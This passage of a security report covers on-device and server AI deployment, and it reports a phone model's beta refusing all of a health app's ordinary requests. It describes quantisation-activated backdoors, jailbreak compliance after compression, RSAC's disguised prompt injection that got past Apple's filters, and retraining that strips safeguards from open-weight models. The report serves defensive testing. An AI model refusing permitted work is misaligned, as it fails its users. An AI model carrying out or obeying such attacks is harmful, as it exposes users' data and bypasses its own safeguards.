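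Kaya then altered the two affected models' weights by the same amount as rounding had, but in random patterns, which barely changed their behaviour on average. Reversing the real rounding errors shifted each model's behaviour in the opposite direction, although neither result was statistically significant on its own. The effect therefore seems to depend on the pattern of errors, and two 4-bit copies of the same model can behave differently.

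An ordinary quality check can miss the effect. When the compression errors were scaled to half their real size, the Llama model predicted text almost as well as the original, but its rate of complying with jailbreaks had already fallen by 5.8 percentage points. None of the 8-bit copies showed a significant overall shift in compliance, so Kaya recommends 8 bits where memory allows. The grader's verdict still changed for 3% to 10% of individual prompts at 8 bits, but these changes mostly cancelled out, so a few altered answers are not evidence that compression has weakened a safeguard.

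Compression can also affect some safeguards more than others. In Agnihotri, Xu and Vath's *Jagged Robustness* (2026), a 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B went along with deceptive requests 53.7% of the time, up from 42.7% before compression, but followed explicit instructions about as well. It also complied with 13 more of the 300 unsafe requests, an increase that could be due to chance.

A smaller model's compliance with unsafe requests rose from 56.7% to 77.6% in its 4-bit version. However, 42% of that version's answers were repetitive nonsense, up from 3%, and the grader may have counted some of them as compliance. Testers should count incoherent answers separately, because they do not give an attacker useful help.

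Agnihotri and colleagues also searched for a piece of text that would make the 4-bit model comply while the original still refused. The best one widened the gap in harmful compliance from 8.2 to 13.6 points, mostly because the original became more cautious. The search required gradients, which the software for 4-bit models could not compute, so they copied the rounded weights into a model in an ordinary format and checked that the values matched exactly. Testers can do the same so that a gradient attack doesn't fail just because of the file format.

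### Backdoors that appear after compression

Quantisation rounds many different weights to the same number. With a step size of s = 0.1, both 0.26 and 0.34 become 0.3. Two models can therefore behave differently at full precision but be identical after quantisation. An attacker can exploit this by publishing a model that passes every test at full precision but misbehaves once someone quantises it.

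Researchers first showed in image classifiers that quantisation can activate a dormant backdoor. In *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021), the backdoor worked on 0.4% to 22% of attempts at full precision and 94% to 100% after quantisation. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) found that two standard toolkits for phone apps could activate such a backdoor with their default settings.

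*Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to GGUF, a popular family of formats for running language models at home. At full precision, the altered Llama-3.2-3B complied with none of the jailbreak attempts, compared with 10.3% for the genuine model, so someone comparing the two might have preferred the altered one. After 4-bit quantisation, the altered model complied with 75.0% of the attempts. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

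In Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues' *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026), compression by quantisation made translation models confuse friend and foe in military messages. The error rate rose from zero to as much as 85.02%. The messages were synthetic, which may have made the attack easier, but the result shows how a serious fault could be mistaken for a poor translation. Some backdoors also still worked under a quantisation method the attacker had not planned for, so finding no backdoor in one 4-bit format does not show that the model is safe in others.

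*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an attack that uses only an adapter, a small add-on file that changes a model's behaviour, so attackers may not need to replace the whole model. *AGENTQ* (2026) shows that dormant backdoors can also affect agents that use tools.

Testing the compressed model works well when compression alone causes the bad behaviour. For example, measuring the jailbreak rate of Egashira and colleagues' 4-bit model would reveal the problem. But the phone backdoors from 2021 also needed a secret trigger in the input, so a tester could examine the compressed model and still miss them.

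Adding random noise to the weights before quantisation can disrupt the attack. Egashira and colleagues found that the right amount of noise differed between models and that too much made a model less capable. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) proposes another way to remove such backdoors. A company that trains and compresses its own model has less reason to worry about this attack than one that downloads a model from a stranger.

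### The test of Apple's on-device model

Apple Intelligence, Apple's collection of AI features, runs a small language model on the device. SecurityWeek's *Apple Intelligence AI Guardrails Bypassed in New Attack* explains that it sends harder requests to Apple's private servers. Other companies' apps can also use the small model, and researchers at RSAC, which runs a large security conference, tested the version those apps use.

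Apps reach the model only through the operating system. According to RSAC's *Rotten Apples*, neither users nor apps seem able to read the weights directly. One filter appears to check each input before it reaches the model, and another appears to check the answer before it reaches the app. If either filter finds unsafe content, the request fails.

In the threat model, an app processes emails, web pages or documents, some of them written by an attacker who wants the app to display something that the filters would normally block. The attacker must make the model abandon the app's task and also get the forbidden content past both filters. RSAC did this by combining an optimised injection with disguised text.

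For each test prompt, the researchers randomly chose a task for the app, an offensive sentence and some text from Wikipedia. They hid the attack in the Wikipedia text and sent everything to the model through the operating system. The attack succeeded in 76 of 100 prompts, so the true success rate is probably between about 67% and 83%. The filters would have caught the same sentences undisguised, so a test with plain text would have made the system look much safer.

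RSAC told Apple about the attack on 15 October 2025. Apple shipped protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4 on 24 March 2026, 160 days later. In a companion post, *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, RSAC's researchers say they have seen no evidence that anyone used the attack in the wild. They estimate that between 100,000 and more than a million people were using vulnerable apps, a rough figure based on the number of app reviews and the assumption that 0.5% to 5% of customers write one.

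RSAC also warns that an attacker might have reached health data or family videos through some apps, but the published test measured only whether the model produced the chosen sentence. Anything else an attacker could do would depend on the data and functions that each app gave the model. The 76% figure also applies to a single attack that Apple has since blocked, so it doesn't show how well the current version would withstand a new one.

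The 160-day interval alone does not prove that running the model on the device slowed the fix. Apple may have spent most of that time investigating the flaw, developing protections or waiting for a scheduled release, and it might have needed just as long to fix a server. Local deployment was more clearly a disadvantage after 24 March, when each device remained vulnerable until its owner installed the update.

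### When anyone can change the weights

Open-weight models give users the most control. Like anyone who owns a device that runs a model, these users can remove filters and decline updates, but they can also retrain the model until it stops refusing requests. A developer who wants a safeguard to withstand retraining must test it against people who can change the model.

Researchers have proposed training methods meant to make safeguards hard to remove. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) tested six and found that they eroded as the attacker continued training. The attacker decides how long to train, so surviving a short attack is weak evidence that a defence works. The paper draws a parallel with the convergence checks that testers run on image classifiers. It also cites earlier work on two of the defences, in which changing the random seed, training data or software settings overturned the original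 conclusions.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion. Such defences have been hard to compare because researchers use different attacks, threat models and measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026) addresses this with a common set of tests and applies nine kinds of attack to 21 open-weight models.

Another approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model has less to reveal if someone disables its refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered the data before pretraining. Its models appeared to resist a larger amount of hostile retraining than earlier studies had tested, though the comparison is rough because the models, data and settings differed. But an attacker who already has the missing material can put it in the prompt or train the model on it. The model may also infer some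 of it from related knowledge.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in October 2026, illustrates the last problem. Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the model's training data and practice tasks but kept general programming. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version that kept the material.

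The previous model had scored only 33, according to Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5*. Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 points, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the increase. Moonshot's explanation is that better general coding data also improved the model's hacking skills. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* says the company built the new model by training Kimi K3 further. That may be part of the reason, since anything K3 had already learned about hacking would probably have remained.

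Colville adds that the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models for cybersecurity and found that it refused no questions on safety grounds. Its protection against misuse therefore depended heavily on what it had not learned. A determined attacker would try to restore the lost skill by retraining the model, and the 81.0% figure does not measure how much retraining that would take.

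Few individuals could run Kimi K3.1 Pro at home, because the file is about 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits per parameter, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. A group that can rent servers could still use it, and Moonshot cannot recall copies that have been downloaded. By contrast, Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced its Hy4 model's hacking abilities before release and Alibaba kept the weights of its latest flagship private.

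### A test plan for a device release

The company with the email assistant could use the following plan before installing it on employees' laptops.

1. Fix the exact version to test, including the model file, filters, written instructions, runtime and settings, and record a hash of each file. Compress the model from a trusted original, because somebody else's copy will have different rounding errors and may contain a backdoor.

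2. Run it on the devices that employees actually use. The runtime's choice of chip depends on what each device supports, as Huang and colleagues explain. Test every combination that the company will allow, including the code that prepares inputs for the model.

3. Send the same requests to the original and to the shipped version. Use harmful requests, jailbreaks, emails with hidden instructions, ordinary messages and harmless messages that resemble attacks. Record whether each answer is harmful, a refusal, useful or incoherent, and have people check a sample of the grader's verdicts. Run an 8-bit copy as well, to see how much the answers vary under light compression.

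4. Compare overall rates, not individual answers. Suppose the grader's verdict changes on 40 of 400 harmful requests. If compression had no overall effect, about half the changes would be for the worse. A split at least as uneven as 27 to 13 would happen by chance only about 4% of the time, so a net shift of 3.5 percentage points (14 in 400) would deserve investigation.

5. Attack the shipped version with methods adapted to it. Give the testers the weights and filters, as a laptop thief would have both. Test the complete system, then repeat the attacks with the filters removed to see how much protection remains if the laptop's owner disables them.

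6. If the safety claim covers people who can alter the model, let testers retrain it. Increase the amount of training until more makes no difference, repeat with different data and random seeds, and report the cheapest successful attack. For a model with material removed from its training data, measure how quickly the missing skill returns.

7. Measure speed, memory use and battery life with every safeguard switched on. If the filter makes the assistant too slow and the developers replace it with a smaller one, the earlier results no longer apply. They need to repeat the comparison and the attacks on the new version.

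## Choosing where to run the model, releasing it and testing again

An organisation may have good test results for its model on both a server and a phone and still not know which version to release. Answering five questions in order, and noting any answer that rules out the server or the phone, helps more than listing the advantages of each. Such a list rarely decides the choice, because one serious weakness can outweigh many small benefits.

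1. Which asset matters most? If it is the user's data, the answer points to the device. If it is the model's weights, or a safeguard that protects people other than the user, it points to the server.

2. Who is the likeliest attacker of that asset? The device keeps data away from the provider's staff and from anyone watching the network, while a server keeps the model away from the device's owner. Against a stranger who hides instructions in a document, the location alone makes little difference, and limiting what the model can do matters more.

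3. Does the defence still work against someone who holds the model? Testers can find out by attacking it with white-box access and adapted methods. If it fails, the model belongs on a server, unless a broken defence would leave people no worse off than having none.

4. How fast must the organisation fix a fault? If it needs the fix in place everywhere within hours, only a server will do.

5. Must the operator see abuse? If the safety claim depends on bans, or on patterns across many requests, the answer points to a server that keeps records. A private server that hides requests from its operator is little better than a device here.

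To estimate roughly how much slower repair is on devices than on servers, suppose that each week, half of the devices still lacking a fix install it. The average device then waits about ten days longer than a server would. About 5% of devices remain exposed after 30 days, and that share takes nearly seven weeks to fall below 1%. These figures exclude the time needed to write the fix. For Apple's on-device model, 160 days passed between the report of the attack and the update.

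If the answers for one asset rule out the server and those for another rule out the device, the organisation can split the work between the server and the device or drop the feature that causes the conflict.

### A warning about explicit pictures

Suppose a hypothetical phone maker wants to warn people before they open a message containing an explicit picture. The pictures are the most important asset to protect, because the feature has to look at everything a person receives, including some very private photographs. The most likely attackers are intruders on the phone maker's servers and curious employees, and neither group can reach the pictures if they never leave the phone.

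The warning itself faces a different attacker, a sender who wants an explicit picture to arrive without triggering it. The phone maker should expect its defence to fail against a sender who has a copy of the model, as the attack on Google's SafetyCore suggests. But when the phone misses a picture, the recipient is no worse off than without the feature, apart from any false confidence it gave them. A fix can wait a few weeks, and recipients can report senders without the phone maker watching anyone's messages. The feature should therefore run on the phone, and the phone maker should claim only that it catches most explicit pictures that nobody has altered to get past it.

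The choice reverses if a dating service uses the same model to stop members from sending explicit pictures. If the check runs on the sender's phone, the most likely attacker is the phone's owner, who can remove the check and so doesn't need an adversarial example. The service also wants to know which members keep trying. Both considerations rule out the sender's phone. If the pictures already pass through the service's server in readable form, checking them there doesn't expose them to anyone new. If the service encrypts messages so that only the two members can read them, a server check would require giving up that encryption. The service could instead run the check on the recipient's phone, whose owner wants it to work, and rely on recipients to report abuse.

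### An assistant for a law firm's documents

A hypothetical firm of 200 lawyers wants an assistant that searches and summarises its clients' documents. Those documents are the main asset to protect. A likely attacker is someone on the other side of a case, who may hand over thousands of files and can hide instructions for the assistant in one of them.

The firm could add a filter, but filters have done badly against adaptive attacks. It would do better to prevent the assistant from sending anything outside the firm and to let it open only the files for the current case. A hidden instruction could still distort a summary, but it couldn't make the assistant send the file to an opponent.

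The firm wants faults fixed within a day, since it can't recall a leaked document. It also has to show that lawyers barred from a case by a conflict of interest haven't used the assistant to read that case's files, so it needs a central record of requests. Both requirements favour running the model on a server rather than on users' devices.

This firm can run an open-weight model on its own machine and so be the operator itself. That removes most of the usual privacy reason for running the model on users' devices, which is to keep data from the operator. Using laptops would even put client files at more risk if each laptop held copies, because people lose laptops. An outside provider might offer a stronger model, but its staff and anyone who broke into its systems would become possible attackers.

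### Splitting the work

A firm of ten lawyers may have nobody to look after a server. It could instead run a small model on each laptop for confidential work, which would keep most private text on the laptops, and send harder requests, such as research on published judgments, to a provider's larger model.

The new risk comes from the program that decides which requests go to the provider. If a language model decides by judging how hard each request is, it will make mistakes. Suppose the lawyers make 400 confidential requests a day and the program wrongly forwards 0.5% of them. The provider then receives two confidential requests a day, or about 500 in a working year.

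An attacker can also cause such mistakes on purpose. Hidden text in a document might make a simple summary look difficult, so that the laptop sends the whole file to the server for help. The server may then mistake the hidden text for the lawyer's own words, much as the email agent in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* trusted instructions that another agent had passed on. The laptop therefore needs to mark which text came from outside, and the server needs to preserve those marks.

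Anyone who has the app can forge a request marked as approved by the laptop's filter, so the provider has to run its own filter on every request it receives. If the laptop answers hard requests itself whenever it can't reach the server, an attacker can also force the lawyer to use the weaker model by blocking the connection.

Testers can check the boundary by putting marked phrases in files and looking for them in outgoing data, as they would with any app, but some of these files should also contain text written to trigger a transfer. Even if no marked phrase leaves in 300 independent trials, the true leak rate could be as high as 1%, or four requests a day for this firm. A fixed rule is easier to verify than a model's judgement. For example, the program could refuse to send anything from a client's folder and show the lawyer the exact text of every other request before sending it.

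Splitting a model's layers between laptop and server is less suitable here, because the laptop would send the server intermediate numbers computed from every request. The provider might be able to reconstruct some of the original text from these numbers, so the firm would have to treat them as confidential too.

### Deciding on release

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, divides responsibility between developers, who create or adapt a model, and system operators, who put it into use. Developers must ensure that whatever they release has been tested for security, and operators must run their own tests before deploying it. A law firm that adapts an open-weight model for its own lawyers has both duties.

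Within an organisation, the decision should go to someone who will be accountable for the harm if the defence fails and who has the power to refuse. At the law firm, that means a senior partner, not the supplier who built the assistant. The supplier knows the system best, but it has a deadline and a reason to believe that its own filter works.

Outside testers have less reason to be lenient, and they try attacks the builders didn't think of. A varied group is likely to find more than a single expert, as in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues. Developers can also ask outsiders to examine the reasoning behind a release. In the last of its five steps, the AI Security Institute sees value in showing the written justification to third parties for criticism, and perhaps publishing a version without the sensitive details. But a review covers only the version the reviewers saw, and OpenAI changed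 GPT-5.5's safeguards after the institute tested them.

Some risk will remain after all this, and the organisation needs to record it in a form people can act on later. An entry for the law firm, with illustrative figures, might contain the following.

- **Finding:** Hidden instructions distorted the summaries of 9 of 150 test documents, or 6%, with a 95% interval of 3% to 11%. No private text left the firm in any of the 150 trials.
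- **Attacker in the test:** An outsider who knew how the filter worked and had 40 hours to prepare documents.
- **What limits the harm:** Lawyers check each summary against the document before relying on it.
- **Decision:** The senior partner accepts the risk until 30 June 2027.
- **Reasons to reopen it:** The assistant gains any tool that can send or delete files, or someone reports a distorted summary in real work.

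The entry includes the number of trials because, by the rule of three, the true leak rate could still be about 2%. The firm should also tell its lawyers about the distorted summaries, since the lawyers have to check for them. ETSI requires this. Developers must tell operators about threats they can't resolve, and operators must pass the information on to users.

### When to test again

A test result applies only to the system as it was when it was tested. ETSI requires a new review of the risks whenever someone adds or changes a setting, and recommends treating a major update as a new version that needs new security tests. It does not define "major", so each organisation has to decide in advance which changes count.

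| What changes | What can go wrong | What to run again |
|---|---|---|
| The model, including further training or compression | Its refusals and its weaknesses both shift | All tests, including adaptive attacks |
| The filter or its threshold | It misses more attacks or blocks more harmless requests | Attacks on the whole system, and the false positive rate |
| The runtime or chip | Rounding or the preparation of inputs differs | The same requests on the old and new versions, then attacks if the answers shift |
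| Tools and permissions | A successful injection can do more damage | The threat model first, then injection tests that use the new tool |
| The operating system | The platform replaces its built-in model or filter, or weakens the isolation between apps | Ordinary and harmful requests on every supported version |
| A newly published attack | Earlier results no longer cover the best known method | The new attack, adapted to this defence |

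Changes to the model's written instructions also belong on the list, and ETSI advises developers to keep a log of them. Not every change justifies another 40 hours of skilled work, so a company can run a static test set automatically after each one and call in skilled testers if the model's behaviour has shifted. Even a weak test reveals such a shift. The company should still schedule regular adaptive attacks, because attackers improve even when the product stays the same.

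App developers who use a phone's built-in model don't control when it changes. In *Foundation Models*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer reports that their health app, which summarises users' own glucose and menstrual cycle data, had worked on iOS 26 since early 2026. On the second beta of iOS 27, with the same phone, code and prompts, the model refused every request. A looser filter setting made no difference, and the developer concluded that the model itself was refusing.

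A reply describes similar refusals in a journaling app that still worked on iOS 26. The reply opens "You could reply with", so a chatbot may have drafted it. The thread is weak evidence of how many apps had the problem, and Apple may have adjusted the model before the final release. But the problem is a good example of a fault that no review of the app's own code would have found.

The developer noticed because the feature stopped working. If a new model refused too few harmful requests, nobody would complain, so developers should test each beta with harmful prompts as well as ordinary ones. ETSI recommends this kind of early access, and separately numbered versions, so that operators can test a changed model before they depend on it. While customers use both iOS 26 and iOS 27, the developer has to test the app with two models.

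### What the rules require in December 2026

The EU's AI Act contains the most direct legal duty to defend AI against these attacks, but the duty covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk. Cooley, a law firm, lists high-risk uses such as hiring, education, law enforcement, credit and biometrics, so the picture warning and the invented firm's assistant are probably not covered. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned data, poisoned components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

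The article does not specify which attacks to run, how much the attacker may spend or what success rate is tolerable. It requires providers to declare accuracy in the instructions for use, but not an attack success rate. Instead, the Commission must encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods. The article also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", which leaves some doubt about whether it covers an owner who removes a filter from their own phone. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, compare the provisions with machine-learning research and find shortcomings that they hope standards will address.

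These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Cooley attributes the longer delay mainly to the late arrival of technical standards.

A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This legal trigger differs from the security triggers in the table, because a newly published attack can make an old system unsafe without bringing it under the Act. A provider might also put off redesigning a weak defence to avoid the Act's duties.

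A ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A general image generator can fall under the ban if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. According to the regulation's explanatory text, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. The assessment must consider foreseeable ways to bypass the safeguards without significant technical modification. A static test set would be poor evidence that safeguards are adequate, because people who want such images will adapt their requests.

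Under the same text, adequate safeguards could include tracking misuse if the provider keeps control of its system through a website. When someone gets round a safeguard, the provider's duty to correct the problem depends on how it distributes the system, and the text mentions open-source releases. A provider whose model runs on other people's computers therefore may not have to do everything that a website operator must.

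European standards bodies are working on the method that Article 15 leaves open. The May 2026 draft of CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) has clauses on when to test, resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, assumptions about what the attacker knows, and acceptance criteria. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use other measures if it justifies this in the technical documentation. DIN, the German standards body, gives 15 July as the end of the public comment period in its listing, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026). The draft carries a warning that it may still change, so a company shouldn't yet treat it as a settled way to comply.

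The ETSI standard is already final and covers AI systems in general, except those academics build only for research. ETSI adopted it in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. Like other standards, it binds a company only if the company adopts it, or if a contract or law refers to it.

The standard requires more testing than Article 15 does. Companies must test before release and also rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use, so a supplier's own results are not enough. The standard only recommends independent testers, and it sets no attacker budget or pass mark. A companion document covers how to assess conformity. Operators must also log system and user actions. An operator that runs the model on customers' phones has to decide where to keep the logs and who may read them, or it could lose the privacy that was its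 reason for choosing the phone.

In the United States, NIST's guidance is mostly voluntary and unfinished. On 9 November 2026, Vassilev and colleagues released a draft successor to their taxonomy of attacks, with comments open until 18 December. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agents and the corresponding defences, and intends it to inform later standards and practice guides. The March 2025 edition is the latest final version until NIST completes the new one.

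NIST has also drafted a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI, and took comments on the preliminary version until 30 January 2026. Betancourt (2026), in *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance*, notes that the profile is voluntary for most organisations and recommends things to consider but sets no requirements. A series of "control overlays", which adapt existing security controls to particular uses of AI, including agents, may give more specific help. NIST (2026) plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

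An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large developers of the most advanced models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, so customers can't yet use their results.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to act sooner. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the six companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have a board committee at each company review compliance by then. These promises carry out an accord the companies signed with President Trump. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* describes the accord's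 standards as voluntary, though Trump called them "morally binding".

CNA reports that the auditors' task is to "monitor model safety", but gives no method, type of attacker or pass mark. The only control it describes concerns models that access computer systems in unexpected ways. An auditor could check for such access without trying to jailbreak the model, poison its training data or steal its weights. Customers who want evidence about those attacks should ask whether the auditor tried them, on which version of the system and with what budget.
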